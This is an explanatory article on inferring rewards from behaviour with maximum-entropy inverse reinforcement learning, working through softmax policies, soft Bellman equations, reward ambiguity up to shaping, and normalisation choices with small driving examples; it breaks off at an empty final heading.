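# Inferring rewards from behaviour under the maximum-entropy assumption, and what happens when behaviour violates it

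## What is reward inference, and what does it start from?

Reward inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve, using a record of what it does. The agent can be a person or a computer program. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In machine learning, reward inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it works in the other direction, from behaviour to a reward function.

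*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of reward inference to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it a standard form and the first algorithms for solving it.

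### The parts of a decision process

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A commuter driving to work can illustrate its few terms.

The state, s, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the junction the driver has reached and how heavy the traffic is. An action, a, is something she can do there, such as taking the tunnel or the bridge. The transition probabilities, T(s′|s,a), give the chance of each next state s′ after she takes action a in state s. If she takes the tunnel at eight o'clock, she might find a clear road with probability 0.7 and a queue with probability 0.3. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

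The reward, r(s,a), is a number that measures how good or bad the action is for her at that moment. A minute of driving might count as −1. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now.

A policy, π(a|s), is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. A driver who takes the tunnel on seven mornings in ten has a policy of 0.7 for the tunnel at that junction. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if she follows a given policy. A companion quantity, the Q-value, is the expected total when she takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

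Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the next states s′, weighted by T(s′|s,a))

Suppose the tunnel has an immediate reward of −1 and leads either to the clear road, with a value of −10, or to the queue, with a value of −30. The average value of the next state is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−30) = −16, so the tunnel's Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × (−16) = −15.4. The bridge has an immediate reward of −4 but always leads to a state with a value of −11, so its Q-value is −4 + 0.9 × (−11) = −13.9. The bridge is the better choice although its immediate reward is worse. An observer who sees only that she takes the bridge cannot tell whether she likes the bridge itself or what lies beyond it. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental challenge of the subject.

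A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. An optimal agent therefore always takes an action with the largest Q-value.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour can skip the reward and copy the policy, by training a model to predict the action from the state. Researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Copying alone gives no basis for choosing an action in a state that the record does not cover. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where following an expert's recorded path does not work because the traffic is different every time. One of the simple methods in the paper's experiments copies the expert's action in states the expert has visited and picks at random everywhere else.

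Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier outcomes of the same actions, can make a learned policy useless, but a planner can compute a new policy from the same reward function. The reward function may need extending if the new environment contains new states.

The same consideration led economists independently to their own version of the problem, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely the mathematics of the two literatures agrees. Economists usually want to know what people would do under an untried rule. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022),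 whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and then simulated the market under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions. Judging whether citizens would be better off requires an estimate of their preferences, which a description of how they buy cars today does not provide.

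In machine learning, researchers more often infer a reward because nobody can write it down. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, because it would need exact weights on factors such as following distance, speed and lane changes. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even the simple task of inserting a peg into a hole has a non-trivial reward function when a robot works from camera images. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

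Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* mentions neuroscientists who want to identify the cost functions that the human sensorimotor system minimises. In AI safety, Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, according to an Alignment Forum post by Owain Evans and a co-author. For these purposes, a reward function that merely reproduces the right behaviour is not enough.

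### Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

In Ng and Russell's version of the problem, the observer knows the agent's policy and the whole decision process except the reward. The task is to find a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

A reward that is the same constant c for every action in every state fits any behaviour, so it is useless as an answer. Whatever the agent does, it collects c at each step, for a total of c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Every policy is therefore optimal, including the observed one. Setting c to zero gives the all-zero reward, which researchers still use as the standard example of the difficulty, for instance in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). They call the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single solution.

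The ambiguity extends well beyond constant rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction by Jordan Alexander, sets out the exact condition that Ng and Russell proved for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the agent takes the same action, a₁, in every state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁, P₂ for the table under some other action, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards, one for each state. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action,

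(P₁ − P₂)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values for an agent that keeps taking a₁. The inequality therefore requires the state that follows a₁ to be worth at least as much, on average, as the state that follows the alternative. A constant R passes with equality, because it makes all states equally valuable. And if some R passes, so does R multiplied by any positive number.

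Allowing rewards to depend on actions adds further solutions. For example, assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else makes the observed policy optimal. Cao and colleagues mention a similar construction. Such a reward function contains no more information than the policy, and it predicts that the agent will keep behaving the same way in any new circumstances.

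More data of the same kind does not help. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant, even if the observer knows the full policy. An agent whose reward is constant is indifferent between all actions, so it may happen to act exactly as though it wanted something.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell picked the reward function that makes the agent's action beat the next best one by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This gives a definite answer that linear programming finds efficiently, but the criterion comes from the analyst. Many real choices are close, and a rule that favours wide margins will misrepresent them.

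How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Abbeel and Ng accept that their method may never find the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, so a policy that accumulates the same expected feature totals as the expert earns the same reward whatever the weights are. That is enough for imitation in a fixed environment, but may not be in a changed one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, stress that reward functions which explain the same behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. For example, a driver who always takes the bridge may care about the view or about saving time. Both explanations fit her record, but they predict different choices if the bridge closes and she must choose between a quick road and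 a pretty one. The ambiguity therefore does most harm in applications that need a reward rather than just a copy of the expert's behaviour.

### From a record to a policy

So far the observer has known the agent's policy. In practice there is only a record of states and actions, and the policy has to come out of it by counting. The empirical policy is the share of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action:

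empirical π(a|s) = (visits to s on which the agent took a) ÷ (all visits to s)

Cao and colleagues use this estimate and note that it converges to the agent's true policy as the record grows, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. With a short record, the estimate can differ a lot from the true policy, so an observer who uses it is solving a slightly different inverse problem. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) makes this explicit by defining an "empirical" IRL problem with its own set of rewards that fit.

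From here on, we use a very small example. Each morning the driver starts at the same junction and chooses one of four roads, A, B, C or D, which all lead to the same office. This gives one state and four actions. Every action leads to the same future, so the actions can differ only in their immediate rewards. An observer watches her choices for ten mornings.

| Road | Times taken | Empirical policy |
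|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that she always does what is best for her. She took both A and B, so both must be best, and their rewards must be exactly equal. C and D can be anything from equally good to catastrophic. Under this assumption, it makes no difference that she took A four times as often as B, although most people would think that the most informative thing in the table. An exact tie is also hard to believe. Rawat and Rust observe that a decision process generically has just one best action in each state, so an optimal agent should not vary its choice there, whereas the policies that researchers estimate from real data are mostly mixed.

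To infer rewards from the frequencies, the observer needs a model of choice, an assumption about how rewards determine the probabilities of actions. A weak model might assume only that better actions are more frequent and equally good actions are equally frequent. Under that model, if all four roads had the same reward, each would be chosen on about a quarter of the mornings, so a split of 8, 2, 0, 0 is evidence that their rewards differ. A stronger model also specifies how much more frequent an action becomes as its reward rises, which lets the observer estimate how much better A is than B.

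The model is an assumption about the driver, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same ten mornings. Economists working on dynamic discrete choice typically assume that she always takes the best road but knows things the observer does not, such as a traffic report she heard on the radio. Under that assumption, B was the better road on the two mornings she took it. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that she values some randomness in her choices for its own sake, which is the maximum-entropy model. Rawat and Rust show that, with a standard assumption about the hidden information, both accounts lead to the same formula, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

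Under this model, the observer undoes the exponential by computing rewards from the logarithms of the action probabilities. The natural logarithm is about −0.22 for A, which has probability 0.8, and about −1.61 for B, which has probability 0.2. C and D have probability zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the calculation gives no usable reward for either.

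## How does the maximum-entropy model say an agent chooses?

The exponential formula that gives no usable reward for roads C and D comes from a general principle of statistics, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. When several probability distributions fit the known facts, the principle recommends the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

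where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The distribution with the highest entropy is therefore the one that assumes least beyond the facts.

### Entropy over whole routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this principle to trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, such as a driver's whole route. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and they required the modelled agent to match the recorded agent's average feature totals. Many distributions over routes usually meet that requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy.

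Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the driver's recorded average is 15 minutes. Taking the first two routes equally often gives that average, and so does taking the first on three mornings in four and the third on the rest. These two distributions have entropies of 0.69 and 0.56. The matching distribution with the highest entropy, 0.90, gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

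Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for maximising something under constraints, show where these numbers come from. Attach a multiplier θ to the requirement on the average and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Write f for the feature of a route, here its length in minutes. Setting the derivative for each route's probability p to zero gives

−log p − 1 + θf + μ = 0, and therefore p = exp(θf) / Z

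where Z is the sum of exp(θf) over all routes. The exponential appears because the definition of entropy contains a logarithm. In the example θ is about −0.083 per minute, so every extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

Ziebart and colleagues interpret θ as the weight in the reward function, so θf is the route's reward. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

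### When outcomes depend on chance

A driver who chooses her turns also chooses her route, provided that each turn always leads to the same street. When outcomes are partly random, she controls only her actions. For that case the 2008 paper multiplies exp(reward) by the probabilities of the chance outcomes along the trajectory, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) call the original argument heuristic and prove rigorously that, of all the distributions that match the feature averages, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's dynamics. Their proof justifies the formula statistically, but the formula can still describe behaviour that no agent could produce.

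Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an example that reduces to a single choice between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge has a certain reward of 0. The tunnel has a reward of 1 if it is clear and −100 if it is blocked, and each happens half the time. The tunnel's average reward is −49.5, so a sensible driver avoids it. The 2008 formula gives the bridge a weight of exp(0) = 1, the clear tunnel a weight of ½ × exp(1) = 1.36 and the blocked tunnel a weight of practically zero. The tunnel's total probability is then 1.36/2.36, or 58 per cent, and almost all of that is for the clear tunnel, as though the driver could choose whether the tunnel was blocked.

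The fault lies in the entropy that the 2008 method maximises. The entropy of a trajectory has two parts, one from the chance outcomes and one from the agent's choices. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain results, even though that uncertainty has nothing to do with how the agent chooses. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the part that comes from choices. This is the causal entropy, which in its discounted form is

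causal entropy = the average over trajectories of −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where t counts the steps. Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts, so a queue that the driver has not yet reached cannot influence her turn at the junction. In an environment without chance outcomes the two entropies are equal, and the three-route example comes out the same under both.

### The softmax policy

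Maximising causal entropy while matching feature averages again turns the multipliers into reward weights. The solution is the policy of an agent that maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus. With a temperature λ to set the size of the bonus, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) + λ × (the entropy of π in state s)

In a single decision with known Q-values, the agent chooses probabilities π(a) that maximise

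Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log π(a)

subject to a total of one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives log π(a) = Q(a)/λ + a constant, and the constant must make the probabilities sum to one. The result is

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. If V stands for λ log Σ exp(Q(b)/λ), the formula shortens to π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/λ). Rearranging it gives Q(a) − λ log π(a) = V for every action, so V is exactly the reward plus bonus that the agent can expect.

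When one decision leads to another, the agent also counts the bonuses it will collect later. Three equations, the first two of which are the soft Bellman equations, then describe its behaviour:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q is now the soft Q-value and V the soft value. If the problem has a last step, a computer solves the equations backwards from there. Otherwise, it starts from any guess and applies the equations repeatedly, which leads to a single solution as long as γ is below 1. Ziebart and colleagues point out that replacing the log-sum-exp in the second equation with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy.

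The equations also fix the problem with the tunnel example. They average over the chance outcomes before taking the exponential, so the tunnel gets its true Q-value of −49.5. At λ = 1, the agent chooses it with probability about 3 × 10⁻²².

The four roads to the office show what the temperature does. Suppose their rewards are 0, −1, −2 and −5.

| Road | Reward | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 0.25 |
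|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.662 | 0.982 |
| B | −1 | 0.244 | 0.018 |
| C | −2 | 0.090 | 0.0003 |
| D | −5 | 0.0045 | 0.000000002 |

At λ = 1 the driver gives up an average of 0.45 in reward each morning and receives an entropy bonus of 0.86, so her soft value is 0.41. At λ = 0.25 she values variety so little that she almost always takes A, and her soft value falls to 0.005. As λ approaches zero the policy approaches the optimal one, and as λ grows without limit all four roads become equally likely. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to λ. Both of Ziebart's papers leave λ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 and rescaling the rewards to match.

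### An optimal agent with private reasons

In the economists' account, an optimal agent acts on information that the observer lacks. John Rust developed the form used here in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of decisions. The model represents the hidden information as a shock ε(a) to the payoff of each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest total Q(s,a) + ε(a). The shocks are drawn independently for each action and each decision from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

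The choice of distribution makes the mathematics work. Leaving aside a constant that sets the average shock to zero, the probability that a Gumbel shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/λ)), where λ measures the spread. The probability that the totals for all the actions fall below x is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

exp(−exp(−x/λ) × Σ exp(Q(a)/λ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/λ))

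Here V is the same λ log Σ exp(Q(a)/λ) as before. The best total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V, and its average is V. A short integration shows that each action has the best total with its softmax probability.

Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus equals the average private shock to the action the agent takes. When the agent takes action a, the shock to a averages −λ log π(a). In the example at λ = 1, this average is 0.41 for road A and 5.4 for road D, so the driver takes D only on rare mornings when something the observer can't see makes it far more attractive than usual. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021), Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues prove that Rust's estimation procedure and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

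We cannot tell from her choices whether she took D for variety or because it was her best road that day, since both readings predict the same probabilities. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, which counts against taking the first reading literally. The second reading relies on the Gumbel assumption, which they call restrictive, and on independence over time, which they say researchers adopt for ease of computation. Roadworks that spoil road A for a whole week would violate that independence.

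### The Boltzmann-rational model

A closely related model keeps the softmax but puts ordinary optimal Q-values into it:

π(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/λ)

Q*(s,a) is the expected reward from taking action a now and behaving optimally from then on. Researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational. It makes random errors in its present choice but evaluates each action as though it would make none later. The two models agree in the four-roads example because the agent makes only one decision. They can disagree whenever one action leads to more later choices than another.

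Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. At the first junction both turns have the same ordinary Q-value, so a Boltzmann-rational driver takes each half the time. The two routes that share a stretch therefore have probability one quarter each, and the third has probability one half. In the maximum-entropy model, having two equally good continuations adds λ log 2 to the soft value of the junction where the two routes split. This doubles the weight of the turn onto the shared stretch, so each route has probability one third.

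Whether it makes sense to treat equal routes equally depends on what the analyst counts as a route. If the two continuations were only two lanes of the same road, the driver would have no reason to prefer the turn that leads to them, and the Boltzmann-rational answer would be more believable.

The same paper compares the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The maximum-entropy model was only slightly better at predicting the route. Its most likely route overlapped with the route driven for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational model. It was considerably better at estimating how likely each route was. Its average log-probability was −6.85, against −7.91, so it gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability.

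### Fitting the rewards to a record

To fit the model, a computer starts with a guess at the feature weights θ and solves the soft Bellman equations. It then computes the feature averages the resulting policy would produce, compares them with the recorded averages, adjusts θ and repeats. In the three-route example, a weight of zero makes the routes equally likely and predicts an average of 20 minutes. The recorded average is 15, so the computer lowers the weight on each minute until the two averages agree, at −0.083.

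This procedure turns out to be the same as maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. Gleave and Toyer give the derivation, which is simplest with λ = 1 and no discounting. The log-probability of each recorded action is Q(s,a) − V(s). By the first soft Bellman equation, that equals the reward for the step, plus the expected soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the present one. Along a trajectory the intermediate soft values cancel, which leaves

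log-likelihood = total recorded reward − V(s₀) + a constant

where s₀ is the starting state. A small increase in one of the weights raises the first term by the recorded total of that feature, and it raises V(s₀) by the total that the model expects. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

recorded feature total − feature total expected under the model

and it is zero exactly when the two match.

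The equivalence requires next states to occur in the record as often as the transition probabilities imply, since otherwise the soft values don't cancel. This is roughly true of a large record but may be far from true of a small one. The equivalence also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Researchers often use a neural network instead. They can still maximise the likelihood, and according to Gleave and Toyer this works well in practice, but the original argument from maximum entropy no longer applies.

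The model is popular largely because it allows for mistakes. If an observer assumes strict optimality, a single detour rules out every reward under which it is a mistake, sometimes leaving only a trivial reward such as all zeros. Under the maximum-entropy model, the detour is merely improbable, and mistakes are less probable the more reward they lose. Any finite record of moves that the environment allows therefore has a positive likelihood under any finite reward, so the observer can always compare rewards. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks.

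Ziebart and colleagues tested this tolerance in 2010 on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering. One method looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal. None existed, so the method produced poor controllers. The optimal controller for the cost function inferred with the maximum-entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost.

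They also prove that, among all models that match the feature averages, theirs has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions, measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actions taken. This is a good reason to use the model for prediction, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights reflect what the agent cares about.

### Why no action has probability zero

The softmax gives every action a probability above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The entropy bonus explains why an agent would choose this way. Moving a small amount of probability onto an unused action lowers expected reward by a fixed amount per unit of probability, but it raises entropy by roughly −log π(a) per unit, which grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero. If the amount moved is small enough, the entropy gain always outweighs the lost reward, however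 bad the action is. Some other measures of randomness have a limited gain, and an agent that maximises one of them can drop an action completely. In Rust's version the shocks have no upper limit, so the road that is worst on average is still occasionally the best choice.

In the model, every available action has a positive probability in every state, at any positive temperature and with any finite rewards. The probability can be so small that nobody would ever see the action, as with the tunnel at 3 × 10⁻²². More probable actions can also be missing from a short record. At λ = 1, a driver with the rewards in the table has about a 37 per cent chance of taking neither C nor D on any of ten mornings.

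## How is a reward computed from action probabilities, and what stays undetermined?

An observer who already has the agent's policy doesn't need to search for a reward that fits, and can solve the soft Bellman equations for it directly. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation, writing Q(s,a) out in full and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′)

If the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, the only unknown on the right is V, the agent's soft values.

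Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about V. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and assign any number v(s) to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces this policy and has v as its soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′)

The rearrangement above shows that no other reward could do it. We still need to check that this one does for any v. Computing Q from this reward and v gives λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v satisfies the soft Bellman equations.

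Could some other function V satisfy them too? Let g(s) be the difference (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the equations leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s′|s,a)g(s′))

In the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at most exp(γ × the largest g). The largest g is therefore no greater than γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

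Counting also shows that the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

The theorem requires every π(a|s) to be positive. The logarithm of a zero probability is negative infinity, and the terms in v are finite, so no choice of v can make the reward finite.

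The theorem requires only that the policy give every action a nonzero probability. An agent that meets this condition has a maximum-entropy reward even if it acts from habit or by tossing coins. A reward that perfectly fits one policy is therefore no evidence that the agent was maximising anything.

### Two rewards for the same policy

Suppose an agent can be in one of two places, the states A and B. In each state it can stay or move to the other, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent moves with probability 0.8 in A and stays with probability 0.9 in B.

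With v = 0 in both states, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities. Staying in A earns −1.61 and moving to B earns −0.22, while staying in B earns −0.11 and moving back earns −2.30. If v(A) stays at 0 but v(B) is 10, staying in A still earns −1.61, but moving to B earns −0.22 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22. Staying in B then earns 0.89 and moving back earns 7.70.

Both rewards produce the same policy. Under the first, an agent in A gets more immediate reward from moving than from staying. Under the second, it gets much less immediate reward from moving, and moves only because of what it can collect in B. The policy therefore doesn't determine which of two actions in the same state has the higher immediate reward.

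The second reward adds 10 to the first whenever the agent acts in B and subtracts 9 whenever an action leads to B. An agent that enters B loses 9 now and gains 10 one step later, which is worth 9 now with discounting, so the two cancel. The only remaining difference is an extra 10 for starting in B, which no action can influence.

Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. For any function c of states, adding c(s) minus γ times the expected c(s′) to the reward raises every policy's value from state s by c(s). Cao and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in ordinary decision processes. In those processes, an optimal policy is usually also optimal for many rewards that shaping can't produce. In the maximum-entropy model, rewards that give the same policy differ only by shaping, once the dynamics, the discount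 factor and the temperature are fixed.

### Choosing one reward

A normalisation removes the ambiguity by adding one condition per state, which is just enough to determine v. Most commonly, the analyst fixes the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in advance. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing, or for keeping to the status quo, to zero, as Rust did in his model of when to replace a bus engine. The analyst can instead require the rewards in each state to average zero.

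*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose among the rewards that fit. It selects the reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the agent visits it in the long run.

The table applies these conditions to the two-state agent. For each reward, the last column gives the predicted probability of moving from A if the agent had a discount factor of zero and so considered only the immediate reward.

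| Condition | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Moves from A if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.80 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.89 | 7.70 | 0.0005 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 14.92 | 0 | −15.73 | almost 1 |
| Moving earns 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average of 0 in each state | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.76 |
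| Least squares | −1.36 | −0.89 | 0.25 | −1.03 | 0.61 |

All six rewards fit the original policy perfectly, but they lead to different policies once the discount factor changes. Choosing an anchor therefore means assuming something about the agent. Setting the reward for staying to zero in both places assumes that the agent doesn't care where it is, so its preference for B has to come from a huge reward for moving there. Setting the reward for moving to zero gives the more familiar explanation that the agent likes being in B. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the anchor is wrong.

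The least-squares rule is an orthogonal projection, so it cannot enlarge errors in the estimated log-policy when they are measured with the same weights. But the rule uses no knowledge of what the agent wants. It keeps the two-state agent's reward for staying in B close to zero only because the agent spends 80 per cent of its time doing that. Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects a representative reward and does not remove the ambiguity.

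Other researchers restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on where the agent is and not on what it does there. In the example, the agent should then end up in B with the same probability from either place, because both ways of getting there lead to the same future. Its actual probabilities are 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B, so no reward of this form fits. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of linear equations that usually has no solution. When it has one, a single policy can determine the reward up to a constant.

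Rewards that can change over time leave even more undetermined, with one free number for each state at each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping one reward for as long as it fits the policy and switching only when it must. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. The recovered reward is easy to interpret, but it is right only if the agent's goals are stable.

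### Computing the reward in two steps

Real problems often have too many states to solve for v by hand. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a general method called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward). The analyst chooses a reference distribution μ(a|s) over the actions in each state and a number g(s) that the average reward under μ must equal. Fixing the reward of an anchor action is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on that action.

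The analyst first estimates the log-policy, by training any classifier that predicts the probability of each action from the state. With λ = 1, the next step is to solve

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (the average of Q(s′,a′))

where the average runs over next states s′, weighted by the transition probabilities, and over next actions a′, weighted by μ. This Q is not the agent's soft Q-value. It is the Q-value of the reference policy μ in an imaginary problem where the reward is the log-policy minus g. The reward is then

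r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (the μ-average of Q in state s) + g(s)

For the two-state agent, if μ gives both actions equal weight and g is zero, solving the equation for Q gives −11.02 for staying in A and −9.89 for moving, which average −10.46. Subtracting the average leaves −0.56 and 0.56, as in the table. Substituting the equation for Q into the last line recovers the formula of Cao and colleagues, with v(s) equal to minus the average of Q, so v(A) is 10.46.

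The equation for Q is linear because it contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, so solving it is an ordinary policy-evaluation problem. Reinforcement learning has many standard methods for this. One starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats with the new Q. The analyst does not have to solve a planning problem for each guess at the reward, and can change the normalisation without estimating the policy again. The method still uses logarithms of estimated probabilities, which are unstable when the probabilities are near zero, so the paper suggests clipping them.

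The normalisation can also be measured from data instead of set by convention. Suppose a hospital has one set of records showing which treatments doctors chose, and another showing how patients with each medical condition fared under the same doctors, but not which treatments they received. If the outcomes measure the reward, their average for each condition is g, and the doctors' policy is μ.

### When the log-policy is enough

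Many questions don't need a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, every reward that fits the policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping adds the same amount, c(s), to the value of every policy from a given state, so it cancels in the difference. The analyst can therefore use the log-policy as the reward to compare policies.

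We can check this by comparing two plans for an agent that starts in A, staying there forever or moving to B and staying there. With the log-policy as the reward, the plans are worth −16.09 and −1.17. With the reward that gives zero for moving, they are worth −4.01 and 10.91. The second plan is better by 14.92 under both rewards.

The same reasoning covers some changes to the reward. If a government charges a known toll for one action, adding the toll to each reward that fits the behaviour produces new rewards that still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same response. However, the choice of normalisation matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

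### Why choices don't reveal the temperature

To add a toll in pounds, the analyst needs to know how much reward a pound is worth, and can't infer that from choices alone. Only the ratio of reward to the temperature λ affects the policy, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A driver who takes A on 80 per cent of mornings and B on the rest values A more than B by λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. Her preference for A and her taste for variety may both be weak or both be strong.

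Setting λ to 1 preserves the signs of reward differences and the ranking of policies, but it makes reward sizes hard to compare between people. A driver whose inferred rewards are twice as large as her neighbour's may care twice as much, or may have half the temperature. Observing more environments doesn't distinguish these explanations if the temperature is the same in all of them, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the action probabilities unchanged in every environment.

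Outside information can fix the scale. If we know that roads A and B differ only in a £2 toll on B, then 1.39λ equals £2 and λ is £1.44.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

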